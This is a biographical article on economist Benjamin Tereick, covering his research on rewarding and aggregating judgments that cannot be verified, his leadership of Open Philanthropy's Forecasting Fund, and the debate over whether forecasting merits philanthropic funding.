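# Benjamin Tereick: economist and forecasting grantmaker

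## Career, and the ideas needed to follow it

Benjamin Tereick is an economist who studied how to reward and combine the judgments of many people. He later led the Forecasting Fund, a grant programme at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaking organisation renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. He joined in August 2023 and led the fund until it closed on 30 March 2026. In that role, he had a strong say in which forecasting platforms, tournaments and research projects received money from one of the main philanthropic budgets in the field.

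He has also argued for some contested ideas. In academic papers, he and his co-authors argued that people can have good reason to answer honestly even when nobody can ever check their answers. As a grantmaker, he defended forecasting as a cause worth donors' money, and he expects AI to make good forecasts cheap.

### Academic career

Tereick took a bachelor's degree in philosophy and economics at the University of Bayreuth, according to an early staff profile at Open Philanthropy. In 2014 he entered the research master in economics at the Tinbergen Institute, a graduate school that Erasmus University Rotterdam runs jointly with two universities in Amsterdam. He finished it in 2016 (Tinbergen Institute, *Placement Benjamin Tereick*, 2020) and began a doctorate in the Behavioral Economics Group at Erasmus. Aurélien Baillon and Dražen Prelec supervised him, and he spent part of his doctorate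 visiting the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In his thesis, *Making Crowds Wiser* (2021), Tereick credits Prelec with creating the field that studies subjective answers nobody can verify, the main topic of three of the thesis's four main chapters. He defended the thesis on 4 February 2021.

Tereick's doctorate came from Erasmus University Rotterdam, which is named on the thesis title page and in his older Open Philanthropy profile. Coefficient Giving's staff profile, *Benjamin Tereick*, credits the Tinbergen Institute instead. The confusion is understandable, since the institute trained him and published the thesis as number 774 in its research series.

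He already had a job by the time of his defence. He applied for posts in the autumn of 2019, and in February 2020 the Tinbergen Institute announced that he had accepted a four-year postdoctoral fellowship at Oxford, starting that September. The fellowship was at the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), founded in 2018, where philosophers, economists and psychologists studied how to do the most good from an impartial point of view. GPI closed at the end of July 2025.

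The choice fitted his interests outside economics. In the preface to his thesis, he thanks the effective altruism community, whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good, and welcomes a post that would keep him close to it. Open Philanthropy had ties to both that community and the institute. The Global Priorities Institute's *Our team* page of June 2022 lists Tereick among the economists as a postdoctoral research fellow, and Luke Muehlhauser, then a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, on the board of advisors.

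At Oxford he worked on incentives for long-term forecasts and forecasts of catastrophic risk, and on aggregation, which means combining many people's judgments into one answer or probability. Such a fellowship left much freedom. The Global Priorities Institute advertised two- and four-year economics posts, in a round that may not have been his, that required no teaching and at least half of a fellow's time on the institute's own research agenda. Eva Vivalt, in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, named Tereick among the colleagues with whom she hoped to do more empirical work, on subjects such as forecasting and the use of evidence. He was also an associate member of Oxford's Department of Economics and an unpaid (non-stipendiary) research fellow at Nuffield College.

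Tereick left about a year before the four years ended. He writes on his research website that he gave up academic research in 2023 to work for Open Philanthropy, and he describes most of his research as inactive.

### Open Philanthropy and Tereick's job there

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. The partnership became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017).

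Most of the money has always come from Tuna and Moskovitz, who have committed to spending nearly all their wealth within their lifetimes. By the time it was renamed on 18 November 2025, the organisation had helped them give away more than $4 billion, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). Other donors were becoming more important, giving over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025 up to mid-November. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that most of this went to global health. The renaming accompanied an effort to attract more donors, and the organisation turned its program areas into funds that outsiders could pay into. The forecasting program, which had begun as a "focus area", therefore became the Forecasting Fund.

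Coefficient Giving's staff investigate and recommend grants, but other bodies award them, including the Good Ventures Foundation, various donor-advised funds and a public charity called Coefficient Giving Advisors. Tereick's influence as a fund leader therefore lay in deciding which proposals to investigate and which to recommend. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* also lists the managers who govern the company that employs the grantmaking staff: Tuna as chair, Moskovitz, Elie Hassenfeld and Alexander Berger.

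In February 2026 Coefficient Giving still listed Tereick as "Associate Program Officer, Forecasting", a modest title for his role. The same profile said he had led the Forecasting Fund since 2023. This is supported by Open Philanthropy's description, by April 2024, of his colleague Javier Prieto, who had arrived two years before him, as working on forecasting efforts led by Tereick. It is unclear what post he has held since the fund closed, because the profile predates the closure and his own website gives no title.

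From the start, the job also involved improving the organisation's own forecasting. Grantmakers at Coefficient Giving often write down probabilities for what a grant will achieve and later compare them with what happened. This helps address a problem the organisation acknowledges in its field, which is that a foundation can misjudge its grants for years without noticing, while a company that misjudges its customers runs out of money. No one can directly observe a reduction in the risk of rare catastrophes, so for that work Coefficient Giving relies on qualitative judgment and intermediate goals. Staff can at least check the probabilities they wrote down for the intermediate goals.

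### What forecasters do, and how to score them

Coefficient Giving, on its page about the fund, describes quantitative forecasting as estimating the odds of future events and later checking the estimates against reality. Some of these estimates come mostly from counting past cases, as when an insurer uses records of a million drivers to estimate the odds of an accident. Judgmental forecasting uses human or AI judgment to put probabilities on future events, such as a particular ceasefire holding until June, when data alone can't settle the number.

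The number matters because a word like "probable" is vague. An adviser who uses it may mean 60% or 90%, and can claim afterwards to have meant either. A stated probability prevents this if someone later checks the forecast against what happened, but often nobody does. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind much of the modern research on forecasting, and the journalist Dan Gardner made this complaint in their 2015 book *Superforecasting*, in a passage that Project Hindsight quotes in *Metaforecasting*: "Often forecasts are made and then … nothing."

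Forecasters can score a forecast only after its question resolves, meaning that it gets a definite answer. Writing a question that resolves cleanly is harder than it seems. For example, "Will people land on Mars by the end of 2035?" leaves unclear whether a crash with a crew aboard counts as a landing. Some questions also resolve too late to be useful to anyone alive today. One of Tereick's examples is whether humanity will spread to other star systems before 2200.

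Once a question has resolved, a formula has to convert the forecast and the outcome into a score, and a careless choice of formula teaches people to misreport. A proper scoring rule is a reward formula under which a forecaster does best, on average, by stating their true probability. The best-known one is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. In its simplest form it is a penalty, the squared distance between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

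Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A forecaster who thinks an event has a 70% chance of happening can report 70%, or a more cautious or bolder number. Her expected penalty is 0.7 times the penalty if the event happens, plus 0.3 times the penalty if it does not.

| Stated probability | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it does not | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
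| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Reporting her true belief gives the lowest expected penalty, whether that belief is 70% or any other probability. If she believes *q* and reports *p*, the expected penalty is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term reflects how uncertain she is about the event, and her report can't change it. The second term is zero when she reports exactly what she believes and grows as her report moves away from it.

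Squaring the distance between forecast and outcome gives the forecaster a reason to report what she believes. If the penalty were the plain distance, she would expect to lose 0.42 by reporting her true belief of 70% and only 0.30 by reporting 100%. She would do best to claim a certainty she does not have, which would badly mislead a client who took her answers at face value.

A forecaster's score on a single question is weak evidence of skill, because an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten. Calibration, which is measured over many questions, is how closely stated probabilities match frequencies. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% happen. Calibration is valuable, but a forecaster can have it while knowing almost nothing. Suppose fifty of a hundred questions turn out yes. Someone who answers 50% to all of them is perfectly calibrated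 and has an average Brier score of 0.25. Someone who says 90% for fifty questions, of which 45 turn out yes, and 10% for the other fifty, of which five do, is also perfectly calibrated, but gets a better average score of 0.09 because her forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones.

Scores of this kind made it possible to test who is good at forecasting. Harford recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) that Tetlock became interested in this question in the 1980s, when he noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going and what would come next. They could not all be right, so their credentials were a poor guide to whose predictions to trust. Tetlock went on to run forecasting tournaments, in which many people answer the same questions and the organisers rank them by accuracy. Those with top accuracy records are called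 superforecasters. When thousands of people enter, some will reach the top by luck, so the label is evidence of skill only if the same people keep doing well on new questions. Tetlock later co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which became a major grantee of the Forecasting Fund.

Prediction markets are another way to estimate probabilities. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays $1 and sells for 62 cents, an observer can read the price as a probability of about 62%. A trader who thinks the true chance is 75% expects to gain 13 cents on each contract she buys, and her buying pushes the price towards 75 cents. The market thus pays people for information and combines their opinions without anyone having to decide how much weight to give each one.

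In his thesis, Tereick sets out an objection to this picture from economic theory. When two rational people disagree about the odds, each one's willingness to bet gives the other new information, which should make both revise their estimates. They cannot both reasonably expect to profit from the same bet, so it should not take place. In 2021 Tereick suggested that this might help explain why prediction markets had not become central to public decisions, despite promising trials and the goodwill of many economists. The argument can only partly explain behaviour because, as he notes, people do bet, on anything from geopolitics to celebrity gossip. It has more force as a problem of market design. The economist Robin Hanson's solution, whose logarithmic version Tereick analyses in the thesis, is a subsidised market, in which a sponsor pays for accuracy and participants no longer have to win their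 money from one another.

Before AI systems could do this work, superforecasters and prediction markets both had practical drawbacks for decision-makers who wanted a good forecast. Alexander (2026) recalls in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters cost thousands of dollars and took weeks, while prediction markets covered a small selection of questions of general interest and were prone to disputes over the wording of resolution criteria. Both methods also depend on questions resolving, because otherwise a tournament cannot rank forecasters and a market cannot pay traders.

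## Rewarding and combining judgments that cannot be checked

Nobody can verify the answers to some questions, such as how happy a person is or how history would have gone had the Mongol empire survived. Other statements are too vague to settle a bet, unlike a prediction of who will win an election. In their 2019 slides *Follow the money*, Baillon, Tereick and Wang give the example of the statement that climate change is due to human activity.

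Tereick's thesis is about two problems that arise when asking a large group such questions. The incentive problem is how to give people a reason to report what they really think. The aggregation problem is how to turn their conflicting reports into one decision.

### When the majority is wrong

Combining opinions by majority vote can fail however large the crowd. Suppose a statement has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, 90% of experts will find evidence for it and endorse it. If it is false, misleading evidence will still lead 60% to endorse it. Most experts endorse the statement either way, so the vote can't show whether it is true.

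Asking the experts how sure they are helps only partly. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, an endorser should be 60% sure that the statement is true, and a non-endorser 80% sure that it is false. If votes are weighted by confidence, the wrong side still wins, by 0.36 to 0.32. Averaging everyone's probability that the statement is true does better here, giving 44%, just below even odds. But a proper scoring rule can't reward people for stating those probabilities carefully, because scoring them requires a known outcome.

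In 2017 Dražen Prelec, one of Tereick's supervisors, and his colleagues proposed a different rule, called "surprisingly popular". They asked people for their own answer and for a prediction of how many others would give it, then picked the answer that was more popular than people had predicted. In the example, endorsers think there is a 60% chance that 90% of the group will endorse the statement and a 40% chance that 60% will, so they expect 78%. By the same reasoning, the others expect 66%. The average prediction is about 73%, but only 60% endorse the statement, so the rule correctly rejects it. If the statement had been true, 90% would have endorsed it, more than the average prediction of about 77%.

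The rule works because nobody is certain which case they are in, so everyone predicts a share between 60% and 90%, while the actual share in a large crowd is close to either 60% or 90%.

### Following the money

The surprisingly popular rule asks people for a numerical prediction, which many find hard, and does not in itself reward honest endorsements. In *Follow the money, not the majority* (Journal of Risk and Uncertainty, 2025), Baillon, Tereick and Wang try to solve both problems with simple bets. They build on the Bayesian market, which Aurélien Baillon, Tereick's other supervisor, introduced in 2017. Participants in a Bayesian market trade an asset whose value is the share of participants who endorse a statement, so the organiser can settle the trades without knowing whether the statement is true.

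An earlier version of the paper, in Tereick's thesis, sets out the procedure:

1. Each participant privately tells the organiser whether she endorses the statement.
2. The organiser draws a separate random price for each participant, with every value between 0% and 100% equally likely. Endorsers may buy the asset at their price, and non-endorsers may sell it at theirs.
3. The organiser checks that somebody has taken the other side. A purchase goes through only if another participant has agreed to sell at the same price or lower, and a sale only if another has agreed to buy at the same price or higher. At least one other person must also have given the same answer as the trader.
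4. The asset pays the share of the other participants who endorsed the statement.
5. The organiser accepts the answer of whichever side made money.

If the price in the example is 72%, endorsers buy because they expect the asset to pay 78%, and the others sell because they expect it to pay 66%. The asset pays 60%, so each buyer loses 12 points and each seller gains 12. The organiser follows the sellers and correctly concludes that the statement is false. If the statement had been true, the asset would have paid 90% and each buyer would have gained 18 points.

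Each participant has her own price, so 72% would be only one of many. The same side profits at any price between 66% and 78%, and outside that range one side refuses to trade. In a group of 100, only about a dozen people would draw a price in that range, so a small group may produce no trades.

The payments also discourage lying. An endorser who pretended to reject the statement would become a seller. Since she expects the asset to pay 78%, she would want to sell only above that price, but no honest endorser would buy there, so the organiser would cancel the trade. If she answers honestly, she gets a chance to buy below 78%, where she expects to profit.

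The theoretical objection to bets between rational people does not apply here, because the organiser acts as an intermediary. A trader learns that at least one person disagrees with her, which she already knew in a large group, but she does not learn how many do. The organiser typically loses money overall on this arrangement.

Baillon's original design used one price for everybody. With separate prices, the organiser learns more about where each side stops trading. The 2024 review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* calls the original design very promising for practical use, but points out that it is really a simple bet, since the organiser fully controls the price.

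### The experiment

Baillon, Tereick and Wang tested the method in August 2019 on US students recruited through the online platform Prolific. They assigned 473 to the betting method and 462 to the surprisingly popular rule. Each task showed two urns of yellow and blue balls in different proportions. Participants knew that one of the urns had been picked at random. Each drew a ball from it and guessed which urn it was. Those in the betting group then accepted or refused a bet on other people's guesses, while those in the other group predicted how many people would make the same guess as they had.

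Each student did 15 of the 30 tasks. In 24 tasks, including one with the 60% and 90% from the example above, the same colour was in the majority in both urns, so a majority vote should do no better than chance. In the other six, a majority vote should be right. For each task and each urn, the researchers drew 1,000 random groups of 100 from the students' answers and counted how often each method identified the urn.

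| Method | Majority should be right (6 tasks) | Majority no better than chance (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, betting participants | 99.7% | 53.8% |
| Majority vote, predicting participants | 95.7% | 51.0% |
| Surprisingly popular rule | 93.2% | 73.9% |
| Follow the money, comparing average profits | 87.3% | 62.8% |
| Follow the money, with fitted curves | 91.5% | 75.0% |

Checking which side made more money did clearly worse than the surprisingly popular rule. The students' bets were noisy, and they accepted about 30% of the bets they would have been certain to lose if everyone had answered honestly. The more successful version uses all the decisions to buy or sell, including those that led to no trade, to estimate the price at which each side stops trading. It then calculates which side would profit. This version matched the surprisingly popular rule while asking participants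 for only two yes-or-no decisions. But it needs a large group, and with groups of 20 its accuracy fell to around 75% even on the tasks where the majority should be right.

Whether the method beats majority voting depends on the mix of questions. Among the betting participants, it gained about 21 percentage points on questions where the majority was uninformative and lost about 8 where the majority was reliable. At those rates, it does better overall if the majority is uninformative on more than roughly 28% of questions. That was true of 80% of the tasks the researchers chose, but nobody knows the share among questions that real expert panels face.

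The experiment is weaker evidence on incentives. In the betting group, 87.6% of reports matched the urn that the participant's ball pointed to. The share was 87.8% in the other group, which was paid only for predictions and not for honest guesses. Students guessing urns have little reason to lie, so we can infer little from the result about experts with a reputation or a policy to defend.

### What the method assumes

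The theory assumes that all participants start from the same odds and know what share of people would endorse a statement if it were true and if it were false. The organiser doesn't need to know the odds or these shares. Students in the experiment could read the figures off the screen, but experts on extraterrestrial life have no such figures.

Profits also show only who was better at predicting the crowd. They indicate the truth only if the truth is what moved the crowd further than people expected. If a mistaken article had persuaded more experts than anyone realised, buyers would profit and the organiser would believe the article's mistake.

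Participants might also work together. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor, in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (2024), recalls criticising a book in 2008 for proposing prediction markets that settle without reference to the truth. Tereick accepts a version of this worry. If everybody reported the opposite of what they believed, they would earn as much as if they were honest. Participants who could coordinate on some outside signal might do even better at the organiser's expense. He therefore recommends keeping participants at least partly anonymous, and says the method can't be used if they discuss their evidence publicly or form coalitions.

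That is a serious restriction for scientific questions. *Collective Intelligence in Science* (2026) argues that for a complex hypothesis, direct exchange of information between experts is an "all or nothing" matter. If so, follow the money is least suited to the questions on which experts most need to exchange information. Structured discussion methods allow this exchange but, as Tereick observes, give experts no new incentive to be honest.

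### More answers and smaller groups

The "follow the money" method handles only two possible answers at a time. Tereick developed choice-matching with Jakša Cvitanić, Prelec and Blake Riley, and it pays for honest answers to questions with any number of options. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) lists their 2019 paper among the extensions of Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum", an earlier scheme that rewards answers that prove more common than people predicted.

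Suppose a company wants honest ratings of a trial product, from one to five stars. It asks each person for a rating and for a prediction of how the others' ratings will be distributed. It scores the predictions with a proper scoring rule and pays each person according to

score = λ × (her own prediction score) + (1 − λ) × (average prediction score of others who gave her rating)

Here λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the company chooses. She receives nothing unless each of the five ratings is chosen by at least one other participant.

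Someone who loved the product will usually expect more five-star ratings than someone who hated it, and will expect others who loved it to make similar predictions to hers. If she claims to have hated it, part of her pay will depend on predictions she thinks are worse than her own. The argument requires people with the same honest answer to make more similar predictions than people with different answers. It can fail when one group is known to be better informed. In a survey about occupations, for example, a respondent might pretend to be a labour economist, because labour economists probably know how common each occupation is.

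Choice-matching needs only two more participants than there are answers, whereas the original truth serum's theoretical guarantee holds only for very large groups. Choice-matching is also easier to explain. Researchers who used the truth serum had often just told people that honesty was in their interest. But the thesis supports choice-matching only with proofs, not an experiment, and the method does not show which answer is correct.

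The surprisingly popular rule can also fail in small groups. Suppose that 10 of 13 experts endorse the statement in the earlier example. The rule accepts the statement because 77% endorsed it, which is more than the average prediction of about 75%. Yet given those votes, the probability that the statement is true is only about 47%, so the group should require at least 11 endorsements before accepting it.

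In Tereick's own proposal, "self-aggregation", the group sets that threshold. Each person votes and states how many opposing votes would change her mind. The organiser converts each answer into a number of votes needed to accept the statement, and uses the average as the threshold. If people reason perfectly and share starting assumptions, no other rule based on their answers does better.

He tested this with about 600 British and American students, again using urns, and simulated groups of five. Perfect reasoners would on average have got 87.1 of 100 tasks right with self-aggregation and 83.7 with the surprisingly popular rule. With the students' actual answers, self-aggregation scored 82.3, the surprisingly popular rule 83.2 and majority voting 76.6. Self-aggregation probably lost its theoretical advantage because the threshold question is hard. Tereick estimated that people's thresholds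 were pulled more than halfway towards the middle of the scale, compared with about a third of the way for their predictions.

### From checkable questions to the distant future

One chapter of the thesis concerns questions that do resolve. It analyses the logarithmic market scoring rule, the version of Robin Hanson's subsidised market in which participants take turns to revise a public probability. Once the outcome *e* is known, the person who made report number *i* receives

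log *r*ᵢ(*e*) − log *r*ᵢ₋₁(*e*)

where *r*ᵢ(*e*) is the probability she gave to that outcome and *r*ᵢ₋₁(*e*) is the probability she replaced. Using natural logarithms, someone who moves the forecast from 50% to 70% gains 0.34 if the event happens and loses 0.51 if it does not. Each participant in effect pays off the previous one, so the sponsor pays only for the improvement from the first report to the last. Starting from 50%, that can't exceed 0.69, however many people take part.

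A participant might still try to mislead the others and profit later by correcting them. Chen and colleagues showed in 2010 that honesty can be an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if the others are honest. Their result covered yes-or-no questions and participants who receive all their private information when the market opens. Tereick extended it to questions with several outcomes and to participants who keep learning after the market opens. In his model, reporting truthfully and immediately is an equilibrium.

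The proof assumes that, once the outcome is known, one person's information does not help predict another's. It also covers only markets in which the organiser rejects any report that no possible information could justify, which would require the organiser to know the exact probabilities of everything participants might learn. Real markets have no such restriction, and Tereick names the unrestricted version as a particularly important subject for further work.

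In his conclusion, he suggests using a market on checkable questions to reward forecasts on distant ones. Participants could forecast whether people will reach another star system before 2200, and also trade on whether there will be a Moon or Mars landing by 2035. Each participant's reward for the 2200 forecast would be the average market profit of those who made the same forecast. This is choice-matching with a prediction market as the second task, and it would pay people within their lifetimes. It would work only if people who disagree about 2200 also tend to bet differently on 2035. Even then, it would reward sincere opinions about 2200, which might all be wrong.

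Tereick took up this subject at Oxford. He also studied forecasts of catastrophic risk there, which pose a further difficulty because there might be nobody left to pay a forecaster who correctly predicted a catastrophe. He does not appear to have published any of this work. The follow-the-money article came out in October 2025, but its central idea was already in his thesis.

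## Whether forecasting deserves philanthropic money

When Tereick joined Open Philanthropy in August 2023, it had been funding forecasting for years without a dedicated team. Luke Muehlhauser's team, which worked mainly on AI governance, handled the grants. On 19 February 2024, Open Philanthropy announced a separate forecasting programme with two full-time staff, Tereick and Javier Prieto, who moved from Muehlhauser's team.

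In *New Grantmaking Program*, Tereick (2024) wrote that the main goal was to improve high-stakes decisions. He wanted to fund projects that would get more decision-makers to use forecasts, or that would supply accurate forecasts on questions that could plausibly affect their choices. He was not yet sure which type of project was most promising and expected to try several.

The team's other job was to run Open Philanthropy's internal forecasting and manage forecasting services for its staff. The two jobs overlapped. Tereick later confirmed that Open Philanthropy had made some of its earlier forecasting grants partly to inform its own decisions, and he expected this to remain an important motive.

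### Where the money went

By mid-2025 the programme had made 31 grants worth more than $44 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting* page. The total had passed $50 million by early 2026. Some of the largest grants predate Tereick's arrival, including those to Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, and to ARLIS, a security research laboratory at the University of Maryland.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Date |
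|---|---|---|---|
| ARLIS | $7,993,780 over two years | Two platforms to help answer policymakers' questions | Before Tereick joined |
| Metaculus | $5,500,000 | Support for the platform | May 2022 |
| FRI | $6,305,675 over three years | Research on forecasting methods and a new platform | Before Tereick joined; amount updated June 2023 |
| FRI | $10,080,000 over three years | General support | Listed by May 2025 |
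| FutureSearch | $356,000 | Research on generating forecasting questions automatically | May 2025 |

The date of the earlier FRI grants comes from Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* entry, and the details of the last grant come from the wiki's *FutureSearch* entry. Both entries reproduce the funder's descriptions. Open Philanthropy lists the $10 million for FRI as two grants, which may include the "major grant" to FRI that Tereick said in 2025 he had recommended that year.

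The $44 million seems to include older grants, since Open Philanthropy dates its forecasting grants back to 2015 and Tereick's team relabelled some early ones as forecasting. If so, the grants in the first three rows of the table, all made before he arrived, account for about 45% of it, and critics who judge the programme by its total are partly judging those earlier decisions.

### Tereick's case

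Tereick's announcement, *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program* (2024), met scepticism on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the highest-rated comment there, a reader asked for a robust case that forecasting was an effective use of charitable money. The reader suspected that effective altruists liked forecasting because many of them were curious people with scientific backgrounds who enjoyed games.

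Tereick replied on 29 February 2024. He conceded that judgmental forecasting had been less successful than one might have expected ten years earlier, and that people could reasonably ask why it wasn't a huge industry. But he thought this was far from conclusive evidence that it had no value.

His basic argument was that more accurate information leads to better decisions. This requires that the information could change what somebody does. Suppose a funder can spend $1 million on a project that would be worth $4 million if it succeeded. The project is worth funding if its chance of success is above 25%, and she thinks the chance is 40%. She could first order a forecast, which she expects to come back at 10% one time in five and at 47.5% otherwise. If it comes back at 47.5%, she funds the project, as she would have done anyway. If it comes back at 10%, she drops the project and avoids an expected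 loss of $600,000. Since she expects that to happen one time in five, the forecast is worth $120,000 to her, and she shouldn't pay more than that for it.

Tereick's critics mostly doubted that real forecasts change decisions often enough to justify their cost. One gave the example of a forecast that Vladimir Putin had a 26% chance of being out of power within two years. Many people would reply "so what?", because the forecast doesn't cover what would follow for Russia or Ukraine.

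Tereick suggested that the market for judgmental forecasts is small because of a free-riding problem. Forecasts based on statistical models are already big business in finance, marketing and sport. Making judgmental forecasting as successful might be harder but possible, yet whoever paid to work out how would bear the whole cost while others copied the results. This is a standard argument for philanthropic funding of research, but it explains less well why few companies buy forecasts, since a company that orders a forecast about its own market can keep most of the benefit.

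Another commenter, Michael Dickens, suggested that executives avoid forecasts because they would be embarrassed if the forecasts beat their own predictions, while any gain would go mostly to shareholders. A critic replied that this didn't explain why business owners weren't paying either. Some customers do pay. Good Judgment sells forecasts, and the Swift Centre applies forecasting to clients' decisions. A Swift Centre representative said in 2026 that it earned most of its income from such projects.

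Tereick cited the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament as an example of success. In it, FRI asked superforecasters and experts to estimate the risks of global catastrophes and try to persuade one another. He said it had "certainly" changed some effective altruists' beliefs, and that these changes had influenced career choices and the allocation of resources, but he gave no details. A pseudonymous critic had already pointed out that superforecasters were far less worried about such risks than the typical effective altruist, and doubted that this had changed how the community spent its money.

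Tereick also pointed out that forecasting had received only about 1% of Open Philanthropy's spending, and said this was unlikely to change dramatically. The roughly $50 million given to forecasting by early 2026 is a little over 1% of the more than $4 billion the organisation had helped its main donors give away by November 2025. The small share limits how much was at stake if the programme failed, but a funder still has to ask whether the money would have done more good elsewhere.

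He expected the argument to take time to settle. He wrote that if the programme looked successful in five to ten years, hard thinking about what forecasts add to decisions would probably have been crucial.

### What counts as forecasting

One commenter asked why Open Philanthropy preferred forecasting to the wider field of foresight, which includes methods such as scenario planning that often involve no probabilities. Tereick was open to projects that combined the two, but he worried that methods without probabilities typically had a weaker theoretical basis than forecasting and no better evidence of effectiveness.

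A contributor to the forum discussion *why is Tetlock-style judgmental forecasting so popular within EA* agrees that forecasting is the easiest of these methods to test, but argues that the others developed over decades to be useful to decision-makers. This is a serious objection to a programme that was meant to improve decisions, because being easy to score makes a method easier to improve but doesn't get anyone to use it.

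The definition of forecasting also affects what counts as evidence of its value. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in the 2024 thread that forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive had probably shifted more altruistic money in recent years than any other research. But it is unclear how much of this work Tereick would call forecasting. He looks at the share of the intellectual work that goes into "quantifying uncertainty" rather than establishing facts or reviewing the literature. Asked about some particular research reports, he leaned towards excluding them. A possible exception was the "bio anchors" report, in which Open Philanthropy estimated when AI training might use as much computation as various biological benchmarks, such as the human brain.

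A long report on AI can change many people's plans without counting as a forecasting success by Tereick's standard. Even if it does count, it is weak evidence that forecasting platforms and tournaments deserve funding, because they work quite differently.

### The critics

One critic, Marcus Abramovitch, is an accomplished forecaster himself. He was the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a prediction market site, for about a year, and he made tens of thousands of dollars on Polymarket, where traders bet real money. Three days after the 2024 announcement, he compared forecasting to the card game Magic: The Gathering, saying that effective altruists enjoyed forecasting and that it was somewhat related to useful things but wasn't really useful by itself.

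It also seemed to him that the money had gone overwhelmingly to community sites such as Manifold and Metaculus, and he saw nothing like a contest between small paid teams to forecast when advanced AI would arrive. Tereick called this "directionally true" but overstated. Open Philanthropy had not funded Manifold, and one of its largest forecasting grants had gone to FRI, which was not a platform. He expected to make more grants for narrowly defined projects now that forecasting had its own staff.

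Two years later, Abramovitch (2026) made the argument at length in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. He estimated that effective altruist funders had put nearly $100 million into forecasting, and argued that so much money should have produced visible results by now. He contrasted this with other causes the same community supported, which he credited with getting hundreds of millions of hens out of cages and saving about 200,000 lives from malaria. He knew of very little evidence that forecasts had improved decisions about anything people ultimately care about.

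Some of forecasting's defenders appeal to "hits-based giving", which means backing many long shots in the hope that a few succeed spectacularly. Abramovitch replied that this strategy also requires funders to stop when the successes don't come. He thought funding continued because forecasting had become part of the community's culture. In his view, it let people feel they were improving the world's knowledge when they were mainly playing a game.

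His total is rough. It covers more than Open Philanthropy's grants, and he agreed to correct it after the Swift Centre denied having received millions. His comparison with malaria also sets a hard standard for any kind of research, because the benefits of research usually depend on many other people's decisions. But he wanted to see some link between a forecast and an outcome, not a count of lives saved, since he included AI legislation that had passed or almost passed among the tangible results of other causes.

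A staff member at Founders Pledge, a charity that has also made forecasting grants, agreed that forecasting had more prestige among effective altruists than the evidence justified, but thought it was too early to know whether the work had been useful.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also worked on AI, made a different objection in March 2024. He thought most of Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants, even if they did some good, had much lower expected value than its grants for AI safety, which aim to prevent AI from causing serious harm. He was thinking mainly of general prediction platforms, where many people each spend a little time on a question. He found the public results of Metaculus and INFER, the platform that ARLIS ran, underwhelming for their cost. He thought they might have influenced decision-makers privately, but he was sceptical.

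Lifland also thought effective altruists overrated superforecasters. He guessed that 30% to 60% of full-time AI safety workers could become superforecasters if they put in the time. He pointed out that deciding whether to fund an organisation is a kind of forecast, and that most people would expect an experienced grantmaker to do it better than a superforecaster. A good record on geopolitics might be little help in deciding who to trust on questions that need specialist knowledge.

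He softened this within days, writing that he was not confident the programme should not exist and that he had probably been too harsh on projects unrelated to AI. He also said the programme's scope differed from what he had expected. The work that most interested him included AI tools for forecasting and forecasts of AI risks by people who knew the subject, and the programme went on to support both. So his objection was more to its early grants than to its later work.

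### FRI's reply

Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, answered Abramovitch's post in 2026. He shared many of the concerns and admitted that forecasting research had had far less impact than he had long hoped. But he said FRI had informed AI companies' policies on what safeguards more capable models require, advised senior US national security officials, and informed research at government agencies. He could not share many of the details publicly.

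His most specific public example concerns Coefficient Giving itself. Forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament suggested that AI systems would soon reach the top scores on most existing tests, and that this progress would do little to settle disagreements about AI's effects. Rosenberg said this helped inspire Coefficient Giving to invite proposals for better tests. The public invitation cites the tournament, which partly confirms this account. But Coefficient Giving was already one of FRI's main supporters, so the example is weak evidence that forecasts can influence people who are less receptive.

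He also listed citations of FRI's work in the press and in major policy reports. He thought the fairest comparison was with think tanks and organisations that publish data for general use, whose benefits are also spread out and hard to measure. The comparison is reasonable, but it supports funding forecasting only if those organisations are themselves good value. Rosenberg said he had been disappointed by most attempts to evaluate them.

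One reader complained that the reply was mostly empty without its arguments about AI. If forecasting was a branch of AI safety, the reader argued, it should compete with everything else in the AI safety budget, which would be a much higher bar. Rosenberg broadly accepted the comparison, since most of FRI's funding had gone to AI work, and argued that measuring AI's progress and risks deserved a place in that budget. This brought the debate close to where Lifland had started in 2024.

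### How to tell whether a forecast changed a decision

The same reader wanted proof that FRI had influence and that this influence was good. Rosenberg agreed that general statements about influence were not enough. Because of confidentiality, FRI had shared its case studies mostly with its funders, who judged their value themselves.

That may be enough for a funder deciding whether to renew a grant, but everyone else has to rely on people with a stake in the answer. Abramovitch warned Rosenberg that people whose jobs depend on forecasting should expect to overrate its usefulness. A funder also has some incentive to believe that its past grants worked.

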